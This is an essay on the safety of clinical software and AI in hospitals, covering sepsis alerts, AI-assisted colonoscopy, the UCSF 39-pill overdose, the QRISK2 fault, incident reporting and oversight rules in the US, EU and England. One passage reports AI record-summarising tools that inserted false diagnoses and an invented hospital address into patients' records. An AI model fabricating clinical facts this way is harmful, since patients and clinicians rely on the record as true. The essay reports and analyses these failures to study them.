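Epic released a revised version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients. Another Michigan study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, suggests how to test such revisions. The original model scored 0.87 on predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and 0.53 on those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model apparently relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered, and a warning based on a doctor's suspicion gives that doctor little new information.

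Other systems have had better results, although these depended heavily on staff. A 2022 study examined a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins and used in five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Since every patient had triggered an alert, the difference reflects the clinicians' response rather than the software. Clinicians may also confirm alerts sooner when the diagnosis is obvious or the ward is quiet, which would exaggerate the benefit.

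Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California, sends alerts from its patient deterioration software to specially trained nurses at a remote centre. These nurses review the patient's record and call the hospital's rapid response nurse if the alert seems justified. Ward nurses saw far fewer false alarms because the remote nurses screened the alerts first. In 19 hospitals that adopted the programme at different times, patients who reached the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days when the programme was active.

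In a Saudi trial published in *JAMA* in 2024, 45 wards in five hospitals switched on an electronic sepsis alert in random order. Deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by 15% in relative terms. The alert used a simple rule based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness. With the alert on, staff more often measured lactate (a sign of poor circulation) and gave fluids promptly. A simple alert that leads to quick treatment may therefore save more lives than a sophisticated score that staff don't act on.

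### Colonoscopy without the software

Some clinical evidence now supports Bainbridge's prediction that people lose skills they no longer practise. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez reports that doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

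Doctors who expect coloured marks on the screen may search less actively when the marks are absent. But the study had no comparison centres without AI, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The workload also rose, from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and doctors find fewer growths when they are hurried.

The results with AI make the interpretation even harder. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. In trials elsewhere, such software has raised detection, so either the doctors had lost so much skill that AI could not make up for it, or something else was lowering detection for everyone. Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose that much skill. A change in attention seems more likely, and it might reverse quickly.

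Sánchez, who searched the literature up to August 2026, still treats the finding as a signal from one before-and-after study. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, cite a 2026 review as evidence of the same kind of decline, but that review repeats an earlier result and is not a replication. They are more worried about trainees and propose regular "AI-off" assessments, much as pilots practise flying by hand. These assessments would also supply the missing data if hospitals began them before introducing the software.

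### What staff do that designers did not plan

A workaround is a way of doing a job that bypasses the intended procedure. At the hospital that Koppel and colleagues studied, nurses were supposed to record each drug as they gave it. This meant stopping the drug round, finding a free terminal, logging in and entering every drug separately, so nurses recorded up to 60% of doses later, often at the end of the shift. The recorded times were therefore unreliable, so junior doctors asked the nurses when patients had actually received drugs such as aminoglycosides (e.g. gentamicin), for which the timing of the next dose matters.

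The doctors' workaround protected patients from the effects of the nurses' workaround. It took time and interrupted everyone, but it added information that the record lacked. Software that calculated the next dose from the record would have used the wrong time, and nothing would have triggered a check.

Some workarounds remove a check instead. In 2008, Koppel and other researchers described 15 kinds of workaround in hospitals where nurses scan a barcode on the patient's wristband before giving a drug. Some nurses kept copies of the barcodes away from the patients and scanned those, so the computer recorded a match even if the nurse was about to give the drug to the wrong patient. The researchers identified 31 causes, including smudged labels, missing wristbands and flat batteries, which disciplining nurses would not fix. Drug cabinets on wards also let nurses take a medicine before a pharmacist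 has approved it, which is essential in an emergency. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* reports that inconveniences such as queues can lead nurses to use this override more widely. Seattle's emergency route around CPOE avoided part of this problem because the hospital had planned it and staff did not have to hide it.

Unplanned work can also make a good tool usable. For their 2020 report *Repairing Innovation*, Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins interviewed staff who used Sepsis Watch, a warning system at Duke University Hospital. Nurses monitored its scores and phoned emergency department doctors about patients at risk. They learned to read the patient's record first, choose a good moment to call, and present the warning without seeming to tell the doctor how to do the job. Replacing the calls with automatic messages would save the nurses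 time but lose this filtering and tact, which tests of the software's accuracy would not measure.

### Finding the cause

Interviews and shadowing are good ways to discover how a system causes problems. Koppel and colleagues heard about doses copied from the pharmacy's stock list, an error that researchers would probably not have thought to count beforehand. But these methods cannot show how many patients were harmed or whether paper prescribing was worse. Mortality figures can show an increase in deaths but not its cause, and in a single hospital they rarely separate the effect of new software from the effects of new staff, new patients or a bad winter.

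Introducing a system ward by ward in random order, as in Sydney, deals with many of these problems, but only until the last ward has switched. It is also less suited to studying skills, because doctors who move between wards take their new habits with them. For colonoscopy, researchers could randomise whole centres to start using AI now or a year later, and give every centre regular days without it. If unaided detection fell only in the centres that had started, neither the season nor a national change in patients could easily explain the drop.

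Hospitals can protect patients without waiting for such a trial. Before Stanford switched to CPOE, its managers drew up 32 measures for the board, including deaths and the time from an urgent order to its result, partly because of what had happened in Pittsburgh. A single hospital has too few deaths to reveal a problem quickly, but a half-hour delay in urgent drugs will show up within days.

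## Incident reports and investigations

A delay in giving urgent drugs shows up in a hospital's figures within days, but a wrong dose given to one patient usually does not. Someone has to notice and report the error before an investigation can show why several safeguards failed together.

### An overdose of 39 pills

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease entered the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. At home he took one pill of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. In the hospital he received 38½ pills at once, which most accounts round to 39. Hours later, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), he became anxious and mildly confused and felt "numb all over". He then had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

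Nearly everything published about the case comes from Robert Wachter, who headed the hospital's medical service and interviewed the staff involved for his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). He also confirmed the error in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), on the hospital's website. Because the many retellings mostly rely on him, they do little to corroborate one another. They also differ in small details, such as the boy's age, which one gives as 12.

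The overdose began after a pharmacist's check worked as intended. Salber, in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, explains that the pharmacist asked the resident, a junior doctor, to change the original order so that the dose would be 160 milligrams, the amount in one pill. The resident typed 160, but the order screen kept the unit from the original order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the software multiplied 160 milligrams by the boy's weight. This came to one pill for every kilogram, or 38½ pills. The active failure was a slip, because the resident meant milligrams and did not notice the unit. The latent condition was the default unit, which carried part of the original order into the order meant to correct it.

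The resident then dismissed an alert, which was a second active failure. According to AHRQ's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), colleagues had advised the resident to "just ignore the alerts". The latent condition was that there were so many alerts, most of them trivial, and nothing made the serious ones stand out. AHCJ's *Health Journalism Glossary* cites Wachter's figures of 30,000 alerts a month for UCSF's doctors and 160,000 for its pharmacists, presumably totals for each group. The alert added new information by comparing the dose with a normal range, but it went to the resident, who had just typed the number a pharmacist had asked for and had good reason to think it was right.

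Ignoring such alerts was normal in at least one other children's hospital. *Analysis Of Electronic Medication Orders With Large Overdoses* (Kirkendall, Kouril and colleagues, 2014) found that prescribers there took corrective action after only 4% to 10% of dosing alerts, and less often when the overdose was larger. One possible explanation is that many of the largest apparent overdoses came from faulty dosing rules or mismatched units, so doctors had learned to disbelieve the most alarming alerts.

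The order next went to the pharmacy, where a pharmacist also dismissed an alert and approved the order. In the 2015 Lean Blog interview *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare*, Wachter says that this pharmacist shared a space the size of a camper van with three others and was getting alerts on every other drug as well. Those working conditions were latent, while the approval was an active failure that depended on the earlier steps. Excess alerts had weakened both the resident's check and the pharmacist's, which makes this a common-cause failure. The number in the order also matched the 160 that the pharmacy had asked for. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports Wachter's view that everyone saw the number they expected and missed the unit.

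Nobody made an error at the next step, when a $7 million robot packed the pills. Wachter says that before the hospital had the robot, a technician would have poured the pills out of a jar and probably stopped halfway to ask what was going on. The latent condition was the loss of this check, which the hospital could remove without realising it existed because the technician's official job was to count pills rather than judge doses. The robot could not replace the check because the approved order was its only information about how many pills to pack.

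The last person who could have stopped the overdose was a nurse covering a shift on an unfamiliar ward. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports that she thought the dose was large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the system showed that she needed 38 more. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the pills.

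The nurse's active failure was a rule-based mistake. Trusting the scanner is a good rule for avoiding the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but the scanner checks only whether the pills match the order. Wachter, who had studied patient safety for 15 years, says he had not realised this until he analysed the case, so it is hard to blame a nurse who had been at the hospital for ten months. The latent conditions were the unfamiliar ward, the misleading reassurance from the scanner and a culture in which a young nurse did not feel free to stop the process. She also told herself that a doctor and a pharmacist must have approved the order. In effect she counted them as two independent checks, although both had approved the same number without reading the unit.

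### What each check compared

The order seemed to pass through several defences, but some of them could never have found this error.

| Defence | What it compared | Could it reveal the overdose? |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to the resident and pharmacist | The order with a normal dose range | Yes, and both appeared |
| Pharmacist's review | The order with what the pharmacist expected | Yes, if the pharmacist read the unit |
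| Robot | The pills with the order | No |
| Barcode scanner | The pills with the order | No |
| Nurse's judgement | The pills with her experience | Yes, and she had doubts |

In this case, having the scanner was probably worse than having none, because it settled the doubts of the one person who had noticed something wrong. On other nights it presumably stopped nurses from giving the wrong drug. A more useful extra check would have used separate information, such as the dose the boy took at home. Even a crude rule comparing that dose with the one ordered would have found a more than 38-fold difference.

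Recalculating a dose does not catch an error in the weight used for the calculation. In a case that AHRQ published, the record of a 17-month-old child wrongly listed a weight of 25 kilograms, and the prescription was for twice the correct dose. According to the commentary, the pharmacy had probably received the same wrong weight, so a pharmacist who carefully recalculated the dose would have confirmed it. The child's mother, who knew roughly how big her child was without the record, caught the error.

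### Lost monitoring in a heart unit

Jabin (2026), in *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data*, analyses a report from a national incident database about a heart intensive care unit. In January 2026, the unit's central monitoring system lost its connection to the server at about 11 a.m. and again at about 1 p.m. During these periods it displayed no live patient data and stored none, and no alert warned the staff. They discovered the problem at 4 p.m., when they tried to look at the recordings. A trained user followed the restart instructions, but the command did nothing and the screen froze, so the IT department had to restart the main computer.

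Nobody identified any harm to a patient, but the missing recordings would have been the best evidence of it. The latent conditions were the lack of a backup and the lack of an alarm for a lost connection. Without such an alarm, a disconnected system is silent, just as a working one is when all its patients are stable.

Jabin classified the incident with five frameworks, including SEIPS, Sittig and Singh's model and a health-care version of HFACS, and concluded that all five indicated system failures and no front-line error. This agreement is weaker evidence than five independent analyses would be, because one person applied all the frameworks to the same short report. Jabin's comparison also lists the human contribution as "not specified" under the World Health Organization's classification, which is different from finding that there was none. However, Jabin did find no unsafe acts using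 HFACS, the framework that covers them most directly.

The report also leaves out facts that could change the answer, including whether anyone was assigned to watch the central screen and what the screen showed during the outages. If it went blank in front of someone assigned to watch it, another investigator might record an omission by that person. The hospital's summary also does not include why the connection failed, so no framework can identify the cause of that failure from the report.

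Jabin warns that an alarm for lost connections could add to alert fatigue unless staff can easily distinguish it from patients' alarms. Another proposal, storing data locally until the connection returns, would add no alarms and would save the recordings, but nobody would be watching the recordings in real time.

### A risk calculator that was wrong for seven years

The heart unit found its fault within five hours, but a fault in British general practice software lasted from 2009 to 2016. It was in the QRISK2 calculator that the software company TPP had built into SystmOne, its patient record system. QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and GPs use it to help decide whom to offer treatment such as statins.

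According to an NHS letter published by Pulse, TPP found in April 2016 that the QRISK2 calculator was misreading some of the codes in patients' records. The fault affected scores only when the software filled in the calculator from the record, or when a practice used stored scores to search for patients. It did not affect scores when a GP cleared the fields and typed in the details, nor did it affect the online version of QRISK2. The British regulator, the MHRA, said the fault could make scores too high or too low, but that the overall risk to patients was low. TPP estimated that the fault had affected 260,000 to 270,000 people, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices, according to Digital Health News' *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*.

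This fault was almost purely a latent condition, because it is hard to call a GP's decision to trust a reasonable-looking score an active failure. Later events would not have exposed the fault either. Suppose a practice offers statins to patients with a risk above 10%, and 100 of its patients have a true risk of 11% but a displayed risk of 9%. Without treatment, about 11 of them would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, instead of the 9 that the scores predict. No doctor could notice two extra cases in a decade. The harm from scores that were too high would be even harder to see, because a patient who takes an unnecessary statin and never has a heart attack appears to have benefited from it.

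In Digital Health News' *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016), TPP described the calculator as "an advisory tool" that supports GPs. That is true, but it suggests that GPs' judgement protected against the calculator's errors, and it mostly did not. To find the error, a GP would have had to re-enter data that the software had filled in to save them that work. TPP or a health authority could have found it far more easily by entering a few dozen varied patients by hand and comparing the results with the scores from the automatically filled data. Testing the formula alone would not have revealed the error, because the formula was correct.

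Correcting the fault also created work for GP practices, which had not caused it. A GP representative explained that practices would have to check whether each change was significant and whether they would have made a different decision at the time. At ten minutes a patient, this would take an average practice about 17 hours.

### False facts in an AI-written record

A false diagnosis may be obvious to the patient, unlike a wrong risk score, which looks much like a right one. In 2025, a man in London was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes, although he did not have the disease. Fortune (2025) reports that Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, had produced a summary for his medical record that falsely listed diabetes and suspected heart disease and included an invented hospital address. NHS officials called the incident a one-off human error.

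Both parts of that explanation are doubtful. "Human error" refers to the person who should have caught the false statements. If that person never read the summary closely, the failure may have been complacency or a lack of time. If they noticed the errors and then saved the wrong version, it was a slip. In either case, the tool's tendency to invent facts was a latent condition. Nobody could know that the failure was a "one-off" without comparing a sample of the tool's other summaries with their original documents.

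The false diagnosis had an effect because the screening service treated the record as fact. An AI tool can cause the same problem by leaving out a single word. England's patient watchdog has described a woman whose AI-written record said she had demyelination, a serious kind of nerve damage, when her scan had shown none. She was a health professional and challenged the record.

In both cases the software added false information to the record. If Annie had instead omitted a real diabetes diagnosis, no letter would have arrived, and the patient might have learned of the mistake only after missing several screenings. False additions therefore probably make up a smaller share of all AI errors than of known incidents.

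Omissions will be harder to catch in discharge letters, because the GP who receives one was not at the hospital. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital has used a language model to draft these letters since August 2025, and the health service plans to introduce the tool nationally. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* reports that the British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs want more evidence of its safety first. A useful test would count important facts missing from the letters as well as false statements in them.

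### What a count of incidents leaves out

Even a large collection of incident reports cannot give a failure rate, because the number of reports depends on four things:

reports = uses of the tool × failure rate × share of failures noticed × share of noticed failures reported

Reports about a tool may double in a year because the tool has become less safe, because more hospitals have bought it, or because a newspaper story has prompted staff to report problems they used to ignore. A collection of reports usually gives only the number of reports, not how widely the tool was used or what share of problems staff reported.

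Staff are also more likely to notice some kinds of error than others. Suppose a triage tool produces 1,000 misses and 1,000 false alarms. Staff notice 10% of the misses and 90% of the false alarms, and report 5% of what they notice. The database will contain 5 misses and 45 false alarms, so false alarms will look nine times as common. If staff think false alarms are too ordinary to report, misses could look more common instead. In the extreme case of QRISK2, a fault could affect more than a quarter of a million people for years before anyone recognised it.

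Counts of deaths have similar problems. AHRQ cites a 2011 *Boston Globe* investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to staff not responding properly to alarms from patient monitors. It also cites a study in which the monitors of 66 intensive care beds produced more than 2 million alerts in a month. Patients evidently do die when staff ignore alarms, but dividing one figure by the other would not give the risk per alarm, because the deaths and the alerts came from different places and the 200 includes only deaths that somebody connected with an alarm.

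Investigators can avoid relying on reports by searching the computer's own records. Kirkendall and colleagues examined all 5.4 million drug orders placed at the children's hospital over two years. About 8% produced a visible alert, and a quarter of those alerts concerned overdoses, or roughly 150 a day. The researchers then used a test copy of the system to work out how the largest errors had arisen. The most extreme overdoses, above 10,000% on their scale, had eight kinds of cause, and the researchers proposed a design change for each.

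This method provides the missing denominator and includes errors that nobody reported, but it does not show how many patients received the wrong dose or were harmed by it. It also finds only orders that the dosing rules define as overdoses. It would find the UCSF order but miss a dose calculated correctly from the wrong weight.

### Causes that depend on the investigator

Even when everyone agrees on the facts of an incident, the recorded cause depends on who describes them. Salber traces the UCSF overdose to how the hospital had configured the order screen. AHRQ attributes it "in large part" to the advice to ignore alerts, and Seegert mentions a simple input error. According to *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015), the hospital's own, broader analysis identified an overly complex ordering program, a nurse on an unfamiliar floor, a busy pharmacy, alert fatigue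 and a reluctance to question authority or the computer. Wong and Pawlicki mention the term "root cause seduction" for the temptation to settle on one cause or a few. A database that allows only one cause per incident could list the UCSF case as a software fault, a prescribing error or a staffing problem.

These choices can change the totals considerably. In an interview with AHRQ, Wachter cites a study of about 100,000 reported medication errors that attributed 6% to technology. He thinks this is probably too low, because a reviewer may blame the doctor who ignored an alert rather than the 57 other alerts the doctor received that day. If one in ten of the remaining errors involved an alert that staff had learned to ignore, counting those would raise technology's share to about 15%. Measuring how often software malfunctions requires leaving these errors out, but a hospital that wants to know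 whether its alerts work needs to count them.

Hindsight also affects what investigators consider an error. Wong and Pawlicki describe hindsight bias as overestimating how well one could have foreseen an incident. Wachter compares the order for 39 pills to a road sign that gives the speed limit as 2,500 miles an hour. The comparison seems fair to anyone who knows the patient had a seizure, but the nurse told Wachter that although the order seemed odd, everything around her suggested it was right. Hospital nurses see plenty of odd orders that are correct, and investigators who start with an injured patient never look at those.

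A hospital could test how much hindsight has influenced a verdict by giving nurses from other wards a set of unusual orders, most of them correct, and asking which ones they would stop. The orders would come with the same approvals and barcode results that the original nurse saw. If nearly all the nurses stopped the order for 39 pills, the hospital would have reason to ask why this nurse did not. If many let it through, retraining this nurse alone would do little to protect the next patient.

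## What regulators require of human oversight

The nurse who gave the 39 pills was the last check on an order that software had helped to create. Regulators often count on a check like hers. In the United States, a tool can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians are able to review its advice. The European Union will require suppliers to make human oversight possible, while England's standards let suppliers and hospitals decide how much to rely on it.

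### The American test

The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision support from American medical device law. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but it rests on four criteria from the statute, and exempt software must meet all of them:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from monitoring equipment.
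2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health professional, rather than a patient.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

The FDA recommends that suppliers meet the independent-review criterion by stating who should use the software and for which patients, and by listing the data it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag any missing or unexpected data. Suppliers can choose another approach if it enables independent review.

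The FDA believes that urgency increases automation bias, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the independent-review criterion. A tool that checks a patient's record for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm is a device, whereas drug interaction and allergy warnings can be exempt.

The boundary is unclear for some tools. The FDA's examples of potentially exempt software include a program that flags low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. The kidney warning in the gentamicin case is similar, but the nurse had hours rather than minutes to act, so a supplier could not easily tell whether the warning is too urgent to qualify. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency moved its limit on urgent decisions from the third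 criterion to the fourth but still did not define "time-critical".

Whether software meets the independent-review criterion depends on what its supplier intends and discloses. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it does not ask them to measure how often clinicians catch wrong advice. Once exempt software is on sale, its makers do not have to report serious malfunctions to the FDA, as makers of medical devices must. The US health secretary can withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, but only after someone has discovered the danger.

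Software for urgent clinical decisions gets more scrutiny when it is regulated as a medical device, but this does not give a nurse who receives a sepsis alert more time to think.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do this must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act explicitly calls automation bias. A supplier can build safeguards into the product or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to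 people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the duties for AI in medical devices now begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Emergency patient triage is also on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, for which the duties now begin on 2 December 2027, so some triage tools may have to comply sooner.

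Device manufacturers had wanted to follow medical device law alone, but most AI devices will also be subject to the AI Act, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may be exempt from the Act's high-risk duties. The requirements could still change, because a recital in the amending regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the European Commission to limit particular duties where device law already gives equal protection.

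The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff using AI knew enough about it, and now they must take measures to help them develop that knowledge. Lawmakers said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened small ones.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on suppliers, the Act neglects design and context as causes of the bias. It also says the duty to enable awareness of the bias is difficult to enforce. An inspector could check that a warning about over-reliance appears on the screen, but could hardly check whether a nurse had it in mind while using the tool. Awareness also might not prevent over-reliance, because participants in several experiments followed wrong advice after being told that the tool could fail.

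### England's safety standards

England has two clinical safety standards for health software: DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it. Manufacturers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Hospitals and GP practices must assess the risks of using the product in their own service. In practice, staff list the hazards in a log, rate them and record the controls for each one, which can include having a clinician check the result.

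The standards have less legal force than their wording suggests. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with such standards and allowed that duty to be extended to IT suppliers, but NHS England expects these powers to be used only for future revisions. Participants in 11 focus groups in 2025 said that the standards did not adequately cover AI, that monitoring after installation needed strengthening and that the means of securing compliance were too weak. According to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*, the consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026.

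One advantage of DCB0160 over the American test is that it applies to the organisation that decides how many nurses are on duty. If a hospital lists a nurse's review as a control, its safety officer can ask how often nurses correct the tool's errors on a busy night, though the hospital has to choose to collect that figure.

### Four conditions for a useful check

A clinician's review is a strong defence only if four things are true when the tool is wrong:

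1. The clinician has relevant information that the tool lacks.
2. The clinician has time to use it.
3. The clinician can tell good advice from bad.
4. The clinician is free to disagree.

All four conditions have to hold in the same case for an error to be corrected. Suppose a tool gives 100 wrong recommendations, and each condition holds for 80 of them. If the conditions are independent, all four hold for about 41. If they tend to fail together, for example on understaffed shifts, all four will hold for more than 41, but the uncorrected errors will be concentrated on those shifts.

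The easiest condition to overlook is that the clinician needs information separate from what the software uses. A triage nurse usually gets some by seeing the patient, but a radiologist looking at the same scan as the software may have none unless the hospital also supplies earlier scans and the patient's history. The FDA's recommendation that software disclose missing data helps, and its rule on images keeps most radiology tools under device regulation. But neither the FDA's test nor Article 14 requires anyone to give the clinician a separate source of information. A hospital could require one through DCB0160, for instance by having a pharmacist compare an unusual dose with what the patient takes at home.

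The time doctors have to review recommendations depends mostly on staffing. If a doctor sees 30 patients a day and needs two minutes to review the basis of one recommendation for each, the hospital has to free an hour of the doctor's day. The FDA recognises this problem in how it treats urgent tools, but a doctor with a full waiting room can also rush decisions that are not urgent for the patient. In Europe, the "support" that Article 26 of the AI Act requires could reasonably include time, though the Act sets no minimum.

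The rules on telling good advice from bad mostly concern disclosure. Suppliers who follow the FDA's recommendations will describe how the tool performs and where its performance is untested or varies between groups of patients, and Article 14 contains similar provisions. This information could warn a nurse that a tool often misses emergencies in elderly people, but it is less useful for spotting an individual error with no obvious pattern. Testing how often staff accept right and wrong advice would best show whether they can tell the two apart, but none of the three sets of rules specifically requires that test.

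Article 14 protects the freedom to disagree most directly, by requiring that people can override the system. A button is not enough, however. If accepting a triage level takes one click and changing it takes a written explanation, or if managers monitor how often each nurse agrees with the tool, nurses may accept levels that they doubt. Article 26 addresses part of this by requiring that overseers have authority. A hospital could go further by making both choices equally quick and reviewing a sample of acceptances as well as overrides. (That would also reveal some correct advice that staff had rejected, an error that rules about oversight tend to ignore.)

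### Just culture and the nearest human

When review fails, the hospital has to decide whether to hold the clinician responsible. Reason recommended a just culture in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, where people report errors because they trust managers not to punish honest ones, but know that some conduct is unacceptable. He opposed a blame-free system because staff would lose faith in one that excused recklessness. He expected culpable acts to be a small minority, and in the *BMJ* he cited aviation maintenance, where reviewers judged about 90% of lapses blameless.

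To decide whether someone deserves blame, Reason used a substitution test that he credited to Neil Johnston. Investigators imagine someone with similar training in the same situation and ask whether that person would have acted differently. If most nurses on the ward would have closed the kidney warning, blaming the one who did achieves little. The judgement might be different if the nurse closed it after a colleague said the patient's kidneys were failing.

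The test has two weaknesses. If a whole team has adopted a dangerous habit, everyone would pass, although the result would at least direct attention to the conditions that produced the habit. Sidney Dekker has also argued that it matters who decides whether conduct was acceptable. The manager who approved the low alert threshold has an obvious interest in finding that the nurse was careless.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who later studied the nurses using Sepsis Watch, described how such blame falls on the nearest person. She compared an operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who becomes a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked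 its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

Elish's argument is about people who receive more blame than their control over events justifies, so it does not excuse a clinician who had real control. The four conditions give a rough way to tell these cases apart. It is fair to hold a doctor responsible if they had the contrary test result, the time to read it, the knowledge to interpret it and the freedom to act on it. If several of those were missing, "the doctor makes the final decision" describes the formal procedure more accurately than it describes how the decision was made.

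*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes a hypothetical junior doctor in a busy emergency department who follows the department's guideline by consulting an AI system about a patient with chest pain. She has been told that the system is more accurate than the average cardiologist. It gives a 76% chance of condition A, so she starts the treatment for A. But the patient has condition E, for which that treatment is dangerous.

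The doctor is at fault under the usual principles of negligence if an emergency specialist would have made the right decision. Holm and colleagues think she was also "set up", because the department rushed her and told her to trust the system. For her, overruling it might feel like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. If the percentages are accurate, about 24 in every 100 such patients do not have condition A, so even well-judged advice would sometimes lead to bad outcomes. A lawyer who sees only the patient with E could easily mistake one of those outcomes for carelessness. However, if the treatment is that dangerous for people with E, both the system's advice and the doctor's decision should have taken into account the option of ruling E out first.

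### The case for a named clinician

There are good reasons to keep one clinician responsible. People may check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Shared responsibility can also lead each person to assume that someone else has checked, as the nurse with the 39 pills did. A named clinician can explain to the patient what happened. Doctors who expect to be blamed for a bad tool also have a reason to object when the hospital buys one.

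Accountability can make people try harder, but it doesn't give them a missing blood test result or more time. It can also push them towards whichever choice is easier to defend. When a decision turns out to be wrong, a doctor who followed the advice can point to the hospital's guideline, but one who rejected it has to explain the decision alone.

Patients can sometimes obtain redress without making the individual doctor pay. Holm and colleagues note that in England a patient could sue the hospital trust, either as the doctor's employer or for its own failure to provide a safe system of care, and might also sue the developer. But the patient still has to prove a breach of duty and show that it caused the injury, which is harder when nobody can explain why the software gave its answer.

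### Compensation without fault

Holm and colleagues propose that AI makes no-fault compensation more attractive. Such schemes pay patients for unexpected harm from health care without requiring them to sue or prove fault. Their argument covers tools that advise clinicians, and they do not claim that it settles the wider debate about no-fault compensation.

New Zealand has had a compensation scheme for all personal injuries since 1974. From 1992 patients injured by treatment had to show a medical error, but a 2005 reform removed that requirement. An injury now qualifies if it was not a "necessary part or ordinary consequence" of the treatment, given the patient's existing illness. Injured patients cannot sue for damages. Staff at the Accident Compensation Corporation collect the evidence and issue a decision, which the patient can appeal. General taxation and a levy on workers fund compensation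 for treatment injuries. The 2005 reform made compensation easier to get and more expensive to provide.

Under such a scheme, the patient with condition E would not have to prove whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer was to blame. Someone would still have to decide which harm was unexpected, which could be difficult when a triage tool delays treatment for a patient who was already very ill. The scheme would not help patients who never learn that software harmed them, such as those with slightly wrong heart-risk scores. Critics also argue that it weakens the deterrent effect of lawsuits. A government could partly address this by charging suppliers and hospitals more when their products or services lead to more claims, but that would give them a reason to dispute claims again.

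### Who reports the error

Each arrangement affects what staff report, and so whether anyone finds the latent condition. Suppose an outdated dose table harms one patient in each of 40 hospitals, and staff notice half of those cases. If they report only 10% of the cases they notice because they fear punishment, a national database will receive two reports, which may look like mistakes by two careless doctors. If they report 60%, it will receive 12, and somebody might notice that all the hospitals use the same table.

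Blaming individuals probably discourages those reports more than anything else does, and the few that are filed may focus on the person. Lawsuits can also reveal faults, because courts can make a supplier disclose documents it would never volunteer. However, this happens only after someone has been hurt and has sued, and a confidential settlement may keep other hospitals from learning about the fault.

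A just culture should lead staff to report more honest slips, provided they trust the people who judge those slips. It may work less well for habits that break a rule. If hospital policy requires nurses to read every warning, a nurse may not admit to closing dozens unread, even though that admission would be the best evidence that the warning threshold is wrong. Managers could encourage such admissions by promising in advance not to discipline anyone for reporting a routine workaround.

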